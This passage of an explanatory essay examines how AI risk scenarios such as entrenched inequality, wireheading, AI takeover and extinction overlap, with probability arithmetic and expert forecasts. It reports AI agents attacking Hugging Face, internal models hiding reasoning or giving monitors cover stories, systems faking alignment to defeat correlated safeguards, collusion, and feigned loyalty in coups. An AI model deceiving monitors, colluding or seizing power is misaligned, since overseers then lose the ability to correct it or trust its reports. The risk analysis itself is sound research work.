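| What keeps the majority alive? | The owners' goodwill, fear or indifference to the cost | Machines' goals or rules that happen to leave people enough |
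| What would extinction require? | A separate cause that kills the owners too | Machines that take or neglect what all people need |

The last row shows a limit on how far inequality alone can lead to extinction. If the owners stay in charge and let everyone else starve, billions die, but the owners and their families survive. Extinction in the strict sense requires a disaster that kills everyone, or a move to the right-hand column.

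Millidge gives several reasons to expect that move, drawing on the history of Europe's landed aristocracies. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but the new fortunes came from factories and railways, which landowners were badly placed to value. Buying a share of everything would have protected them, but the fastest-growing firms were new and outsiders could not easily buy into them. Owners also have trouble supervising managers who know the business better than they do, and AI managers would know far more and act far faster.

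Even small losses compound over economic generations. If newcomers take 1 per cent of the original owners' share in each generation, the owners have about half left after 69 generations. If newcomers take half each time, the owners have less than 1 per cent left after seven. Millidge suspects that established owners today keep less than half per generation, and that faster growth would shorten each generation. Wealth that passes to other people stays with humanity, but humanity as a whole loses its share if the newcomers are AI systems that can hold property.

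Some commenters on Millidge's essay object that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answer that this average leaves out families that lost their wealth to revolutions, land reform and conquest. Millidge accepts that many aristocrats' descendants live better than their ancestors did, which supports the prediction of relative decline and counts against the prediction of ruin.

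A stronger objection is that industrialists worked for themselves, whereas AI systems might work faithfully for their owners. One commenter compares this to an Industrial Revolution in which the aristocrats' factory managers and workers were all devoted to making the aristocrats richer. The aristocrats would then have lost little. Whether entrenched inequality leads to loss of human control therefore depends partly on whether owners can make very capable systems reliably loyal. Legal ownership doesn't guarantee this control, since OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nothing suggests that it wanted the attack.

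Thompson goes further and sees a contradiction in expecting AI to do everything while property law stays the same. He thinks machines killing everyone is a more likely danger than a few people hoarding all the capital. The contradiction isn't strict, since a machine could be extremely capable and still obey its owner. But he has identified two conditions that must both hold for a very long time, and the owners' grandchildren would need to understand the machines well enough to notice if either condition failed.

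The two branches can also occur in sequence. A few families might rule for a century and then lose control, which would end the inequality in power. Concentrated ownership could make loss of control more likely, because fewer people would supervise the machines. It could also make it less likely, because a small group can agree to shut them down more easily than 8 billion people can. Neither effect obviously outweighs the other.

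### Keeping a powerless majority quiet with pleasure

Most people have reason to resent owners who remain in charge. The owners could share their wealth or pay for more police, but artificial pleasure might be cheaper than either. Kulveit and colleagues expect that land and energy could become unaffordable while thinking gets very cheap, so that people short of necessities have plenty of absorbing virtual worlds and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind.

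A household budget shows how this could happen. Suppose a family has 100 units a month and spends 60 on food, rent and energy and 40 on entertainment. The cost of the necessities then rises to 95, and the price of entertainment falls to a hundredth of what it was. The family is much closer to ruin, but its last 5 units buy more than twelve times as much entertainment as the 40 used to. Companies that compete for attention could produce this outcome without anyone planning it, by making whatever people find hardest to put down.

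Cheap entertainment becomes wireheading only when people give up their other pursuits. Wireheading and entrenched inequality then occur together, and the wireheading helps to maintain the inequality.

The majority could also become content first, which would give the owners time to entrench the gap. Over a few decades the owners might replace human soldiers with machines, rewrite property law and let elections become a formality. If the majority then lost interest in the pleasure and wanted its power back, it would no longer have the means to take it.

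Pleasure would probably not be enough to pacify everyone, because some people would refuse it. If only 5 per cent of 8 billion people did, those 400 million would be enough for an uprising against human police. Pleasure is therefore more plausible as an addition to automated surveillance than as a substitute for it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the two separately and present both as possibilities, not forecasts.

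It could also remove a reason for keeping the majority alive. Owners who fear a revolt have a selfish motive to feed people. That motive disappears once the majority is too absorbed in pleasure to revolt and too weak to succeed. People's survival then depends on the owners' goodwill or on the low cost of supporting them. And if the owners take up the same pleasures and stop supervising the machines, they can lose control without a fight.

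## Shared causes, and measures that lower one risk while raising another

The chances of two outcomes can be linked even if neither leads to the other, because they may share a cause or one may prevent the other. Harms that are too small to be catastrophic can also add up to a catastrophe. A measure aimed at one outcome therefore often changes the chances of others.

### Causes that raise several risks together

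Competition between AI developers is one shared cause. A company that expects a rival to launch first has a reason to cut its testing short, which makes loss of control more likely. It also has a reason to automate work faster than people can retrain, and if it wins, its owners may end up with much of the world's wealth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls causes like this "risk amplifiers" because they make misuse, misalignment and wider social harm more likely and more severe. Its other amplifiers are accidents, corporate indifference, failures to coordinate, and capabilities that arrive sooner than experts expect.

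*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. Assuming organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest, and a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the 16.6 per cent is far from an estimate of extinction risk. Competition causes harm mostly through other risks on the list, such as weapons and dangerous capabilities, so the ratings probably count some harms more than once.

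The experts also rated the risks in a future with practical safeguards. There, they put the chance of catastrophe from competition at 10 per cent or less, but still put it above 10 per cent for inequality and for the centralisation of power. This suggests that they do not see competition as the only cause of the other two risks.

A flaw in an AI system's goals can also be a shared cause, because many organisations may run copies of the same system. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on the same models, they may fail together. One flawed model could mismanage a power grid, mislead a government and keep millions of people hooked on entertainment. Weak institutions are another shared cause, because a government that can't stop a company from releasing an unsafe system probably can't tax the company's owners either.

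The appropriate response depends on whether one risk causes the other or both share a cause. If inequality led to extinction, redistributing wealth would reduce both risks. But if racing causes both and neither affects the other, redistribution would leave the risk of extinction unchanged, while slowing the race would reduce both risks.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine turning the planet into paperclips. An accumulative catastrophe starts with smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

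Her example of the second kind is set in 2040. Civilisation has so far survived, but fabricated news and video are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

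Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have got through the same blackout. In this scenario, extreme inequality helps cause the collapse, so the two are not alternatives.

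Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to be fast and global, but not permanent, and the world did recover from the acute phase of the pandemic. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier research, describe the probability of an irrecoverable collapse as extremely low. The 2040 example therefore makes a better case for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading.

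Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects at once. She answers that the world is this complicated, and that researchers could watch for warning signs and simulate how failures spread. But she says they have yet to build and validate such models, so for now nobody can measure how close a society is to collapse.

In July 2026 Barak similarly guessed that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess" of many factors. These could include milder forms of the other scenarios on his list, such as a global shift of power towards authoritarian countries. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* compares the result to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved intended.

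He sketches one way it could happen. Job losses turn the public against AI. Data centre construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve what they have for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release. From then on, only AI companies and the security services use the strongest models. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

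The guess is less bold than it sounds because the category is so broad. Barak describes it as a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above", and almost any real disaster has several causes. But his story shows a weakness in checking risks one at a time. The job losses, the attack and the shortage of computing power all fall short of catastrophe, so someone who assessed each one separately could conclude every time that the world was safe. The ban on new models, a safety measure meant to prevent misuse, also backfires by helping to start the arms race.

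### When one outcome blocks another

An AI takeover would end rule by a human elite, or prevent it from starting, because it would take power from everyone, including the rich. Elite rule could also prevent an AI takeover, because a small group with firm control of all advanced AI could stop anyone else from building a system that escapes human control. Racing to build advanced AI makes both outcomes more likely, but once one has happened, the other may become less likely.

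Rule by a small group might not protect humanity from an AI takeover for long. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that political and military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Leaders who seized power this way would have to trust those systems, since most people would oppose the coup and could hardly be asked to supervise the AI. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, the coup would have given them most of the power they needed to take over. But if they had the chance to take power for themselves and handed it to their leader instead, that would be some evidence that their loyalty was real.

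Blocking also means that preventing an AI takeover can make lasting rule by an elite more likely, because the elite is still there to rule. Most people would probably consider that a good exchange, but Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that it might not be, partly because future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Forethought calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in it. The comparison is also hard to apply, because a person who takes over the world is probably more ruthless than a random person, and an AI system that does so is probably worse than a typical one.

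### Safeguards that fail together

Most engineers who work on dangerous technology use several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose developers have ten safeguards, each fails 10 per cent of the time, and any one is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

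Even a partial correlation can remove most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI systems learn to fake good behaviour in a way that defeats all ten safeguards. The chance of total failure is then at least 5 per cent, however many more safeguards of the same kind developers add.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI and asked whether each might fail under seven conditions:

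1. Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety.
2. AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
3. Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
4. AI systems collude with one another.
5. Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave much more widely.
6. Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
7. Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

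| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles. | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system. | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 (1 is unclear) |
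| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. | 3, 7 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals. | 1 (2 and 4 are unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results. | 1, 7 |

The first three techniques are inexpensive and fit easily into the way companies train their models, but they fail under almost the same conditions. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. There is already some evidence of the third condition. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources, who say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden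 their reasoning or given monitors a cover story.

A safety technique that often fails can be more valuable than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the other techniques in use. Debate and representation engineering are a promising pair because at least one of them works under six of the seven conditions, though nobody has yet shown that they work well together. Scientist AI has the fewest clear weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company in a race has a strong reason not to use it. Racing makes AI more dangerous and also pushes developers towards safeguards that fail under the same conditions.

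The two authors call their analysis exploratory. The table shows where a technique might fail, not how often, and some entries are debatable. For instance, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. They also left out monitoring and other controls on finished systems, which might still work when training has failed.

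### Control against distribution

Barak places policies on a spectrum from control to distribution. Control includes limiting the strongest models to governments or trusted organisations, keeping AI research secret and restricting open-source models. Distribution means giving many people access to strong AI and making governments and companies more transparent about how they use it. Control mainly protects against misuse and loss of control over AI, while distribution mainly protects against the concentration of power. Barak thinks neither extreme would end well and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable dangers.

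The right balance depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, which favours distribution. Cheap programming makes it affordable to fix old bugs, and even a small hospital could have AI agents watching its network all day. He is less sure about biological weapons, because many attackers could get the materials and lack only the knowledge. Restricting what models tell people about these weapons could buy time, but open-source models keep improving, so he wants governments to use that time to build other defences.

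By November 2026, the main example of this conflict was access to the strongest models. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. Tests had shown the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the models inside the companies and sell products based on them for science, mathematics and business.

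Keeping a model internal makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but does much less to prevent loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models. Keeping models internal would also leave a few companies with exclusive use of the most powerful systems, which is what people worried about coups most want to avoid.

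Barak, who is affiliated with OpenAI, had argued against this kind of restriction in July. He considers national security and the training of new AI systems the most sensitive uses. He thinks that if a model is reliable enough for those, developers should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. A closed setting also has fewer people to notice when something goes wrong. He accepts that a model with a billion users faces different attacks, but he thinks good monitoring would deter many of them. For example, a North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if he risked only a refusal, but not if he might expose his whole operation.

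If a model is too dangerous to release, then by the same reasoning it may be too dangerous to use internally. That would be a reason to stop training such models rather than to publish them. The argument shows that internal use needs strict standards, but it doesn't show whether any current model meets them.

A pause in AI development involves a similar trade-off. It could give safety research time to catch up, which Barak considers the best argument for it. But it might also protect the companies that are already ahead, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of countries that already had the bomb. The inspections needed to enforce a pause could also concentrate power. Policies can combine the two ends of the axis, however. The proposal *AI 2040 Plan A* includes full transparency about research and broad access to AI. Kasirzadeh similarly recommends central oversight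 of the most advanced AI and many separate bodies that watch for smaller harms building up in their own sectors.

### How alignment could make some futures worse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment research also involves such a trade-off. They consider AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of thinking. Such an AI may take over if it is misaligned, and alignment reduces that risk by making it do what its operators want. But the operators may want to take over themselves, and they couldn't carry out a long plan with machines that don't follow orders.

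The trade-off is avoidable in principle, because it depends on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would leave nobody out to be exploited. But today's alignment methods align a system with whoever applies them. A small amount of further training can also undo a model's refusal to do harm, which makes models that anyone can download and modify the easiest to misuse. Partial alignment could be the best compromise or the worst. A partially aligned system might be too weakly motivated to seize power and too unreliable to help a dictator, or it might obey one catastrophic order and still act against its operators later.

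The "near miss" argument holds that partly successful alignment could replace extinction with something worse. An AI with goals unrelated to ours might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to fill the future with minds like ours. An AI that almost shared our values might keep people alive, or create huge numbers of new ones, and get some important detail wrong. If it had a crude idea of happiness, it might wirehead everyone permanently, or create minds that suffered from severe mental illness. If it cared about only a few people, it might help them keep everyone else in servitude. In the most extreme version, a sign error in its objective makes the AI minimise what it was supposed to maximise.

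Something similar happened in the 2016 US presidential election. When a suspicious email reached the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, a member of the IT staff replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got in, whereas a reply of gibberish would probably have done no harm.

On this view, the risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody does alignment research and zero if the research succeeds completely. It peaks somewhere in between, so further research raises the risk before the peak and lowers it afterwards. Nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on now.

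Critics can object that the target may be larger than the argument suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a companion website with a page titled *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* The page says that alignment need not be perfect to produce excellent results, because skilled designers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. Small misses would then be harmless. But the page also denies that a "mostly aligned" AI would produce a mostly acceptable future, so there is little reason to expect the same of larger misses.

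The comparison with unrelated goals is also uncertain. A paperclip-making AI might simulate suffering creatures if that helped its work, and its goals would give it no reason not to. An AI with roughly human values might at least avoid causing the worst agony. Developers could catch the crudest mistakes, such as a reversed sign, by having separate teams check the system's goals, but a subtly wrong idea of happiness would be much harder to spot.

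Even if the argument is right, it may be a reason to change alignment research rather than do less of it. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* describes "fail-safe" measures, meant to ensure that if alignment fails, the result at least does not involve vast amounts of suffering. But an AI forbidden to follow a harmful plan may choose the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. Whether a near miss would be worse than extinction depends on moral views as well as on facts about AI.

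### Measures that help in several scenarios

Barak thinks some measures would be good in most cases, and he puts better technical safety first. It directly reduces the danger of losing control, and it would make AI trustworthy enough to use in overseeing governments, as he wants. By preventing accidents, it would also reduce public panic, which makes a hot mess less likely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument suggests an exception. Methods that only make AI more obedient also help operators with bad intentions. Methods that reveal a system's hidden goals, or limit what it can do, restrain both the system and its operators. For example, an audit for secret loyalties could catch an AI working for itself or for the head of the company. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves recommend making systems harder to manipulate, developing ways to control AI that may be misaligned, and above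 all good governance.

Stronger defences outside the AI systems would also help. Secure software, early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work in much the same way whether the attacker is a terrorist, a government or an AI. These defences would also be useful against natural pandemics. This breadth is valuable because, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, blocking one route to catastrophe can leave others open. But they would do nothing about a gradual, legal transfer of power to machines.

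Oversight is useful against both human and machine takeovers. Davidson and colleagues want governments to supervise the most advanced AI projects more closely, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a fault or a secret loyalty in one company's model would affect only some of those systems. Dung and Mai's analysis suggests that if all the providers use the same alignment techniques, their models may fail at the same time, so governments would also need providers that use different techniques.

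Barak suggests using AI for some of the monitoring. Governments could let an AI monitor read classified files that they would never show to a human inspector, because they could erase its memory afterwards. AI monitors could also look for signs of misuse in private conversations without any person reading them, under strict rules about what they may report and how long anyone may keep the data. This would protect privacy better than human surveillance, but only if someone supervises the people who write the rules.

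His last proposal is to share the economic gains widely. That would reduce inequality directly and remove one of the grievances that set off his hot mess. He expects AI to bring enough growth to pay for a much larger safety net and still reduce the US deficit. But people would still depend on the state in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the safety net's long-run value depends on another of his proposals, to update the law so that governments can't use AI for mass surveillance or to seize power.

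## Adding up probabilities when scenarios overlap

Adding the separate probabilities of these outcomes would overstate the chance that at least one of them occurs, because some trajectories contain more than one outcome.

### The arithmetic of overlap

For two outcomes *A* and *B*,

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

The first two terms each count the trajectories that contain both outcomes, so the third removes one of the two counts. For three outcomes,

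P(*A* or *B* or *C*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) + P(*C*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* and *C*) − P(*B* and *C*) + P(*A* and *B* and *C*).

Adding the probabilities of the three outcomes counts a trajectory with all three outcomes three times. Subtracting the probability of each pair then removes it three times, so the probability of all three together has to be added back once. This is the inclusion-exclusion rule.

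Suppose two outcomes have a 20 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the outcomes | Both occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0% | 40% |
| Independent | 4% | 36% |
| Always occur together | 20% | 20% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. However the outcomes depend on one another, the chance that at least one occurs lies between the largest single probability and the sum of the probabilities, capped at 100 per cent. If four outcomes each have a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is therefore between 20 and 80 per cent, and about 59 per cent if they are independent. Adding up the probabilities of the disasters, as Bostrom suggests, gives the upper limit.

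If the probabilities of two outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent, the outcomes can't be mutually exclusive. A forecaster who gives one outcome 70 per cent and another 50 must give at least a 20 per cent chance to both happening. If one outcome entails another, the probability that at least one happens is the larger of the two. For example, extinction ends human influence, so if "permanent loss of influence" is defined to include extinction, adding the two probabilities counts extinction twice.

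The overlap is easiest to estimate as P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*). Suppose a forecaster gives entrenched inequality and extinction a 20 per cent chance each, but thinks extinction would have a 30 per cent chance if inequality became entrenched. The overlap is then 6 per cent, and the chance of at least one of the two is 20 + 20 − 6 = 34 per cent.

With three outcomes, knowing the probability of each outcome and each pair isn't quite enough to calculate the chance that at least one occurs. If each outcome has a 20 per cent chance and each pair an 8 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 36 per cent when the three never all occur together, and 44 per cent when any two are always accompanied by the third.

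The plain sum still gives the average number of outcomes per trajectory, which is 0.6 in the same example. If all three outcomes occur together 4 per cent of the time, at least one occurs in 40 per cent of trajectories, and those trajectories contain 1.5 outcomes on average.

### Two ways to avoid double counting

One repair is to divide trajectories by a yes-or-no question before adding anything. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether AI has contributed to a specified catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which they call *C*. They write *E* for the event that at least one of their three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) occurs. Then

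P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*),

where *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if the catastrophe happens. Every trajectory either contains the catastrophe or doesn't, so the two parts can't overlap, and the formula needs no assumption about independence. If the catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance and humanity would avoid every endpoint in 70 per cent of cases, the first part is 6 per cent. Another 5 per cent for a gradual loss of influence without any catastrophe would bring the total to 11. Leaving out the second part amounts to assuming that a gradual loss can't happen.

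Overlap between the endpoints still affects *Q*, though. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity would have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints. Multiplying these probabilities gives a *Q* of 51 per cent, but that is correct only if the endpoints are independent. *Q* would be 80 per cent if the endpoints always occurred together and 40 per cent if no two ever did.

*Q* can also mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of safety. Suppose new safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, but mostly prevent catastrophes that humanity would have recovered from, so that the chance of a catastrophe that leads to an endpoint falls only from 6 to 5 per cent. *Q* drops from 70 to 50 per cent although the world has become safer. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the joint probabilities.

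The other way to avoid double counting is to put the categories in order and assign each trajectory to the first one that fits, as Critch and Tsimerman do with mass killings that involve AI. The total is then the probability of the first category, plus the probability of the second without the first, and so on.

This makes the total correct, but the size of each category now depends on its place in the order. If two independent causes each have a 20 per cent probability, the first contributes 20 points to the total and the second contributes 16. Critch and Tsimerman's scheme puts intentional killing by an AI system last, so that category's share would understate how often an AI intends to kill.

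Outcomes can still overlap when the causes are ordered. In the story that illustrates the taxonomy's last category, two AI systems win a world war with the help of human allies and rule over the survivors. The systems keep the survivors entertained, and many fall in love with AI companions meant to placate them. Later the systems build an economy that doesn't need people and use the survivors as raw material. This one category therefore includes disempowerment, something close to wireheading, and mass death.

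The five categories also don't cover every kind of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates, so a total based on their scheme would miss a wireheaded population that slowly died out. The total would also include some futures with survivors, because they count scenarios in which almost everyone is killed.

### Forecasts that divide one catastrophe among scenarios

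In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all. In the first scenario, a single hostile system gains control of the world. In the second, many systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence turn on people once they are capable enough. In the third, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, permanently reducing human influence. The last two are a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse.

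The mean answers were between 15 and 18 per cent for each named scenario and 25 per cent for the catch-all, but individual respondents disagreed. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, and 96 per cent of respondents gave some scenario 10 per cent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

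The survey's wording dealt with only some of the overlaps between scenarios. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals excluded cases in which either of the first two scenarios also occurred. But a respondent who expected a war between people to end with influence-seeking machines in charge had no clear rule to follow. The three researchers later acknowledged that mutual exclusivity was a weakness of the survey.

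Suppose a respondent thought that 30 per cent of catastrophes would combine war and influence-seeking machines in this way, and split them evenly between the two scenarios. Each scenario would get 15 percentage points from these cases, although it would be present in all of them. The answers therefore measure how researchers divided catastrophes among the scenarios, and the chance that a given scenario plays some part in a catastrophe could be considerably higher than its share.

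The survey's medians also can't simply be added together. They were 10 to 12.5 per cent for each named scenario and 20 per cent for the catch-all, which comes to between 70 and 82.5 per cent instead of 100. The shortfall doesn't mean anyone made a mistake, because medians don't add up as means do. Suppose three forecasters consider two mutually exclusive outcomes. The first gives 30 per cent to one outcome and zero to the other, the second does the reverse, and the third gives zero to both. The median for each outcome is zero, but the median chance of getting one or the other is 30 per cent.

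### Christiano's estimates in 2023 and 2026

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, published a set of estimates in 2023 that shows how such figures can nest. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He gave 20 per cent to most people dying within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46 per cent to humanity irreversibly damaging its future in that period. The three figures add up to 88 per cent, but the last already includes the other two:

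| | Most people die | Most people survive, but the future is irreversibly damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No AI takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Inclusion-exclusion gives the same answer. The probability of takeover, mass death or both is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31 per cent, and the other 15 percentage points cover failures such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

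The table also implies that takeover and mass death are strongly dependent. Most people die in half of the trajectories with a takeover but in only about 12 per cent of those without one (9 out of 78). If the two were independent, they would coincide in 4.4 per cent of trajectories instead of 11 per cent.

These calculations are more precise than the estimates justify. Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. He did not strictly limit the takeover figure to ten years, although he thought nearly all the risk fell within that time. He used "most people" to mean more than half, which is far short of extinction.

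A figure can easily lose its context when someone else repeats it. Grey and Segerie list Christiano's 46 per cent beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent, just after a survey's estimate of extinction risk, though they warn that people define "doom" differently. Christiano's estimate of extinction should be no higher than about 20 per cent, since that was his figure for the deaths of most people.

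In November 2026 he was far more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that the risk was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

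Comparing the coin flip with Christiano's 2023 estimate of 22 per cent exaggerates the change, because that estimate already allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. In 2023 he also guessed that the risk would be about 50 per cent if nobody made such efforts, a condition closer to development at full speed, though not identical to it. His timing has changed more clearly, since he now expects much of the danger within three years.

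Neither 2026 figure is a probability of extinction. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people can't stop them. He treated deaths separately, saying it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or soon after. He had gone further in September, warning that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Multiplying the coin-flip estimate by the one-half from his 2023 table would give a 25 per cent chance that most people die, but it would combine guesses made three years apart, and he may have changed his mind about how a takeover would go.

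Wells also quotes him as saying that an AI accident is the most likely reason that most people in the room would die. This doesn't by itself put the chance above 50 per cent, because a cause of death with a 30 per cent chance is the most likely one if every other cause has a lower chance.

### Surveys that merge extinction with disempowerment

Many surveys avoid double counting by asking about several outcomes in one question. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the question, adding the word "unimpeded", and put it to an audience who had chosen to attend a discussion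 of the subject. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. These attendees were leading figures in the field, so they know the arguments well, but people who find the arguments unconvincing are less likely to work in the field or attend the summit.

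Asking about extinction or disempowerment in a single question gives a usable total, but it doesn't reveal the probability of each. If someone answers 5 per cent, their probability for either outcome could be anything from zero to 5 per cent. The two probabilities could add up to anything from 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how much the outcomes overlap. Of two people who both answer 25 per cent, one might put the probability of extinction at 25 per cent and the other at zero.

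The wording of the merged question can also exclude some scenarios. Entrenched inequality leaves some people in power, so a respondent could reasonably decide that the human species had not lost its power. The same is true of human wireheading controlled by a small elite. A low answer to the merged question is therefore not evidence that the respondent thinks these outcomes are unlikely.

The shorthand "p(doom)", often used in public debate, is even less precise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

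Forecasters also divide totals by cause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, with about 10 points from AI, as a probability of extinction, but Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe. Forecasters who divide a total this way must decide how to count a catastrophe with more than one cause, such as a nuclear war that an AI system helps to start. Counting that war under AI raises the AI share and lowers the nuclear share without changing the total.

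### Why the first event can't reveal dependence

When two events prevent one another, even unlimited data cannot show how strongly they depend on each other. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* for laboratory animals exposed to several possible causes of death. An animal dies only once, so a researcher sees when it died and from what, but never when another cause would have killed it.

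The same problem would arise with takeovers. Suppose somebody had records of 100 civilisations over a century. AI systems took over permanently in 20 of them, a human elite did in another 20, and neither happened in the remaining 60. Assume that either kind of takeover prevents the other. How many human takeovers would there have been if AI takeovers were impossible?

| What would have happened to the 20 civilisations that AI took over | Human takeovers out of 100 |
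|---|---|
| None would have had a human takeover | 20 |
| They would have faced the same steady risk of one as the others | About 23 |
| All would have had one before the century ended | 40 |

The records contain nothing about what the 20 civilisations would have gone on to do, so they fit all three rows equally well, and even a thousand times as many records would not help tell the rows apart.

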